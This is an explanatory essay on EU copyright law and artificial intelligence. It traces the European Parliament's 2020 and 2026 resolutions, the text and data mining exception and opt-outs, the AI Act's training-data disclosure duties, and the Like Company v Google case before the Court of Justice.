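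The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a research institute in Munich, was more categorical than Parliament. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law* (Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, April 2021) stated that autonomous output would "clearly" not be eligible for copyright, and that whether AI-assisted work qualifies would depend on the case. The researchers also considered whether the EU should create a new right for AI-generated output, and found neither of the usual justifications for intellectual property persuasive. The first, that creators deserve rights in what their personality and effort produce, does not apply without a human creator. The second, economic justification is that where copying is cheap, people may produce too little unless the law lets them exclude copiers, but nobody had shown that AI output suffered from this problem. The researchers put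 the burden of proof on those who want the new right.

Séjourné's draft proposed protecting AI-generated works "in order to encourage this form of creation", but offered no evidence that there was too little of it. His argument looks weaker now that an image costs almost nothing to generate. Developing the AI system is expensive, but Drexl and colleagues thought that trade secrets, contracts, unfair competition law and technical measures already protected algorithms and models well enough. Protecting every generated image would mostly reward users who had invested very little.

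Some AI output has legal protection even without copyright. As Hugenholtz and colleagues pointed out, related rights may cover sound recordings, broadcasts and films that have no author, and the database right may cover a database that an AI produced with substantial investment. Trade marks also do not require an author, so a company may be able to register an AI-generated logo that has no copyright. In paragraph 17, Members asked for clarification of trade mark and design protection.

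### Parliament's position since 2020

The Commission adopted its experts' main conclusions in an intellectual property action plan, published on the same day as the study. Parliament responded in a November 2021 resolution that asked for clear criteria for protecting inventions made with the help of AI, but did not revive Séjourné's copyright proposal. Nicola Lucchi's 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Generative AI and Copyright*, recommended that fully machine-generated output remain unprotected and that the EU harmonize the criteria for AI-assisted works.

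Members took a firmer position in March 2026. In paragraph 25 of the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), they insisted that fully AI-generated content that does not meet the established criteria should remain ineligible for copyright, and that its public domain status should be clear. The word "remain" implies that such content is already ineligible under existing law, whereas in 2020 members thought only that it might be. They also dropped the fallback plan for common rules and the recommendation about ownership. In paragraph 28, they demanded clear labels on purely AI-generated content.

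The 2026 text gives less guidance on the third picture. Members restated the Court's two conditions for a work but did not say how much prompting or editing satisfies them. In recital AD, they wanted to classify content as either "AI-generated" or "human-created", depending on whether it meets the criteria for copyright. That leaves no separate category for AI-assisted creations, which Parliament distinguished from AI-generated ones in 2020 and which now include a great deal of commercial art.

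Members also worried that countries' inconsistent rules would let companies choose whichever suited them. In 2023, for example, the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an image that a user had made with AI, but the US Copyright Office refused it for the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*.

If Parliament wants AI output to be in the public domain, denying it copyright is not enough. *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*, a commentary on the 2025 draft of the resolution, notes that most related rights have no threshold of originality, and therefore supports stating explicitly that AI output is in the public domain. Without a change to related rights, anyone could be free to sing an AI-composed song while a company still controlled the recording.

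## What does it say about training data and trade secrets?

Developers train AI systems on many texts, pictures and recordings whose copyright belongs to others. In paragraph 17 of the resolution, the European Parliament said that existing copyright exceptions, such as the one for text and data mining, should determine when developers may do this. It proposed no new exception and no new right to payment. Some amendments that Slaughter and May described took a similar position, stating that training on copyrighted works needed no new policy.

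### How the text and data mining exception works

The exception comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers any automated method of analysing digital texts and data to find information such as patterns or trends. A linguist whose program looks for new words in ten years of newspapers is mining text. Copyright doesn't restrict the search itself, but the program usually has to copy the newspapers first, and copying requires permission unless an exception applies.

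Article 3 of the directive lets universities, libraries, museums and similar institutions copy works they have lawful access to for scientific research, even if the rightholder objects. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access, including a company building a commercial chatbot, copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the rightholder has reserved that use, which is usually called opting out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's code. Neither article entitles the rightholder to payment. A novelist who publishes stories on her website therefore has to opt out in advance if she wants to refuse AI companies or charge them for a licence.

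An amendment in the culture committee, listed by Parltrack, would have mentioned both lawful access and the right to opt out. Members named the exception in paragraph 17 but left out these two conditions, which authors care about most. They also did not adopt amendment 134, in which Breyer asked the Commission for guidance on collecting in one public place the opt-outs that machines cannot read (Parltrack has the full text). His concern proved justified in December 2025, when a Hamburg appeal court held that a picture agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English in its terms of use, had not been machine-readable in 2021, so a photographer could not rely on it.

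### Data records, sharing and bias

An opt-out is of little use to authors who cannot find out whether a developer respected it. In recital D, members acknowledged that AI can make it harder to trace intellectual property and so prevent human creators from receiving fair pay. Legal Affairs amendment 119, also on Parltrack, would have required developers, deployers and users of AI to keep an auditable record of the data used throughout a system's life. In paragraph 17, members wrote only that such records could make it easier to trace the use of protected works, without requiring anyone to keep them. Even the amendment would not have given authors a right to see the records.

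The European Parliament preferred that companies share non-personal data, such as readings from machines, voluntarily and under fair contracts, including licences. In paragraph 22, it supported the Commission's plan to have vehicle makers, AI developers and tourism businesses agree on the conditions for sharing their data. Voluntary sharing works best where each company has something the others want, because a manufacturer that alone holds the data its rivals need has little reason to share it.

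Members also argued in paragraph 17 that one of the most efficient ways to reduce bias in AI is to make as much non-personal data as possible available for training, within the limits of EU law. The argument came from the culture committee and from Breyer's amendment 133. Breyer added that developers often choose works in the public domain or under free licences, partly to avoid being sued, and that this skews their training data. He proposed more flexibility to use protected works. Members kept his point about making more data available, but they also asked the Commission to consider the use of public domain data, which he had identified as part of the problem.

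More data does not always help. An X-ray program trained on a million scans of adults will not get better at reading children's scans by training on a million more of adults. Developers may also need personal data, such as patients' sex or ethnic origin, to find out that a system works badly for a group. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

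### Deepfakes

Séjourné's draft mentioned deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video) only because they might be based on copyrighted data. Members widened this to deepfakes made from what the European Parliament's English summary calls "misleading, manipulated or simply low-quality data", whether or not the data were copyrighted. They worried that mass manipulation could destabilise democracies, and asked for better media literacy and fact-checking tools.

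Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of deepfakes. If someone puts a politician's face into a fake video, the photographer, not the politician, usually owns the copyright in the original photograph. Under the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. In March 2026, the European Parliament went further and asked the Commission to investigate measures to protect people whose personal characteristics others imitate without consent. It also wanted digital services to have a clear obligation to act.

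### Was the database right worth keeping?

In paragraph 19, members welcomed a possible revision of the directive that created the database right. Breyer wanted to repeal the directive. In amendment 85, listed by Parltrack, he wrote that the Commission's 2005 evaluation had found that the right reduced European database production. A culture committee amendment made the same argument, but the resolution included neither call for repeal.

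Breyer overstated the evaluation. The Commission had found that production fell back to about its earlier level, and called the right's economic effect unproven. That is still a poor result for a right meant to encourage investment, and it would have justified asking for more than a "possible" revision.

The EU later limited the database right. Under Article 43 of the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data, the right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by connected products and related services that the Act covers, though it still applies to other collections. For example, a car maker cannot use the right to keep brake readings from a driver who wants to give them to an independent garage. The Act also requires companies to share such data with the product's user, whereas Parliament had emphasised voluntary sharing in 2020. Parliament welcomed a revision in the resolution, but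 in terms too general to show that it influenced Article 43.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The assessment that members requested in paragraph 10 was to cover trade secrets too. In paragraph 12, they described reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it or taking it apart) as an exception to the protection of trade secrets and to copyright in computer programs, and mentioned the legal challenges it creates. Breyer's amendment 92 had ended with the words "of core importance for innovation and for research", which could refer to either the exception or the protection. Members removed the ambiguity by writing that the protection is crucial.

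The law allows less reverse engineering than the word "exception" suggests. The 2016 trade secrets directive lets people study, dismantle and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid duty not to. A separate directive on software lets a lawful user observe and test a program, but normally allows them to decompile it (translate it back into something like its original code) only to make other software work with it. A hospital that installs an X-ray program on its own computers could learn a good deal about the program by feeding it test scans. Reverse engineering is harder with a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the user never possesses the model and the terms of service may forbid using its answers to build a competitor.

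The members who proposed amendments disagreed most about what public authorities should be able to see. In amendment 73, Breyer argued that authorities need access to code and data to enforce rules on trustworthy AI, and that intellectual property "shall not obstruct such access". He wanted the public to have access too for some high-risk systems, such as those that governments use on citizens. The internal market committee's draft opinion stressed protecting trade secrets, especially in any detailed requirements for high-risk AI. One amendment there added that trade secrets should never limit authorities' ability to analyse algorithms. Another accepted the need for secrecy but called for protection for whistleblowers and investigative journalists.

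The adopted text omits most of this, including Breyer's right of access and the protection for whistleblowers. Members kept the statements that intellectual property protection must be compatible with other fundamental rights (paragraph 10) and that the European Data Strategy must balance wider access to data against intellectual property and trade secrets (paragraph 18). In paragraph 12, they asked the Commission to look for adequate ways of testing products, for instance module by module, without extensive disclosures that would expose secrets or make the products easy to copy. In paragraph 17, they demanded that all AI decision-making systems be fully transparent, but they didn't explain how to reconcile this with keeping secrets.

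The AI Act is closer to Breyer's position on access for authorities than on access for the public. Under its rules for high-risk systems, supervisory authorities can examine documentation and training data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. This seems better than the resolution's approach, because authorities can investigate a dangerous system without revealing its design to competitors.

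### What must developers disclose about training?

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has imposed two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for detecting and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The first duty supports the view that the text and data mining exception covers the training of such models, since requiring providers to respect opt-outs from it would otherwise make little sense.

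The published summary gives authors less information than the record in amendment 119 might have. Under the Commission's template, a provider lists its main data sets and the websites from which it took the most material, but not individual works. A photographer might learn that a developer copied a large picture site, but not whether it copied her pictures. The duty to publish a summary dates from negotiations on the AI Act after ChatGPT's release, and there is little basis for crediting it to the 2020 resolution, which imposed no such duty.

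### Parliament's demands in 2026

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. About 74 per cent of those voting supported it, compared with 89 per cent for the 2020 resolution. Parliament now started from the view that copyright law was insufficient for licensing works to generative AI, and saw evidence that developers had widely ignored opt-outs, used pirated copies and failed to seek licences.

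The strongest new demand was for developers to provide an itemised list of every protected work used for training. If a developer did not fully meet the transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had used the protected works in question unless it proved otherwise. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer, because it knows what it copied and the author usually doesn't. A developer that lost such a case would also pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs.

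A complete list may be impossible, though, because there is no complete register of protected works to check billions of web pages against. A developer could list the addresses it copied from, but could not reliably say which pages contain protected works or who owns them. If courts required a complete list, the presumption would apply to almost every developer, including careful ones.

Members also wrote in recital Y that information about third-party content does not constitute a trade secret. This is doubtful as a general statement, because a developer may have spent a lot of money finding out which sources produce the best model, and a full list would reveal them to competitors. Yet in paragraph 12, members asked for trade secrets to be taken into account in records of web crawling. Lawmakers could still require disclosure despite the list's commercial value, but they would be choosing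 between two interests, not applying the definition of a trade secret.

Parliament wanted voluntary collective licences negotiated sector by sector, and rejected a single worldwide licence for a flat fee. It also asked the Commission to examine immediate payment for past uses. Such a payment would be a new charge if the text and data mining exception covered those uses, because developers would have owed nothing at the time. If the exception did not cover them, developers may already owe damages for infringement. In 2020, members had asked for fair licence agreements only in connection with sharing non-personal data, though they raised a similar worry about creators' pay in recital D.

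Parliament proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trade marks and designs, manage a central list of opt-outs in a few standard machine-readable formats. This resembles the central access to them that Breyer had wanted in 2020. New tools would not cancel earlier opt-outs. Members, who were especially concerned about the press, wanted a stricter rule for uses beyond training, such as a chatbot looking up a news article to answer a question. Developers would need the rightholder's express consent for these uses, even if the rightholder had not opted out.

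Parliament also wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. Copyright is normally territorial, so a company could otherwise train its model in a country with looser rules and then sell it in Europe.

### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard. According to REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, a user asked the chatbot to summarise an online article about a singer's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton, and it gave a detailed answer. Like Company also alleged that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reports that the Court's Grand Chamber heard the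 case on 10 March 2026, the day Parliament voted.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. But he added that the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works.

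This is much closer to Parliament's position in 2020 than to its position in 2026. In March, members had recalled that exceptions must pass the three-step test, which limits them to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm rightholders. Szpunar concluded that the test did not require a different reading of the exception, although he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He does agree with Parliament about piracy. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites.

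The exception may not cover everything that happens in training, either. In November 2025, a Munich court held that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

Szpunar was stricter about the chatbot's answers, so Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated the opinion as a defeat for the company. Szpunar thought it mattered whether the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier. To him, it also mattered whether the answer merely related facts or recognisably reused the article's expression, so that the user no longer needed to read the original. A chatbot can therefore tell users about the dolphins, but it may infringe the publisher's right if it closely reproduces the article. Parliament's demand for express consent would restrict chatbots more, because it does not depend on how closely the answer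 resembles the article.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The same objection applies to Parliament's voluntary licences. A right to refuse is of little use to a small news site that depends on Google for most of its readers and fears losing them.

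The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice on the training questions, they will not settle whether the exception covers training.
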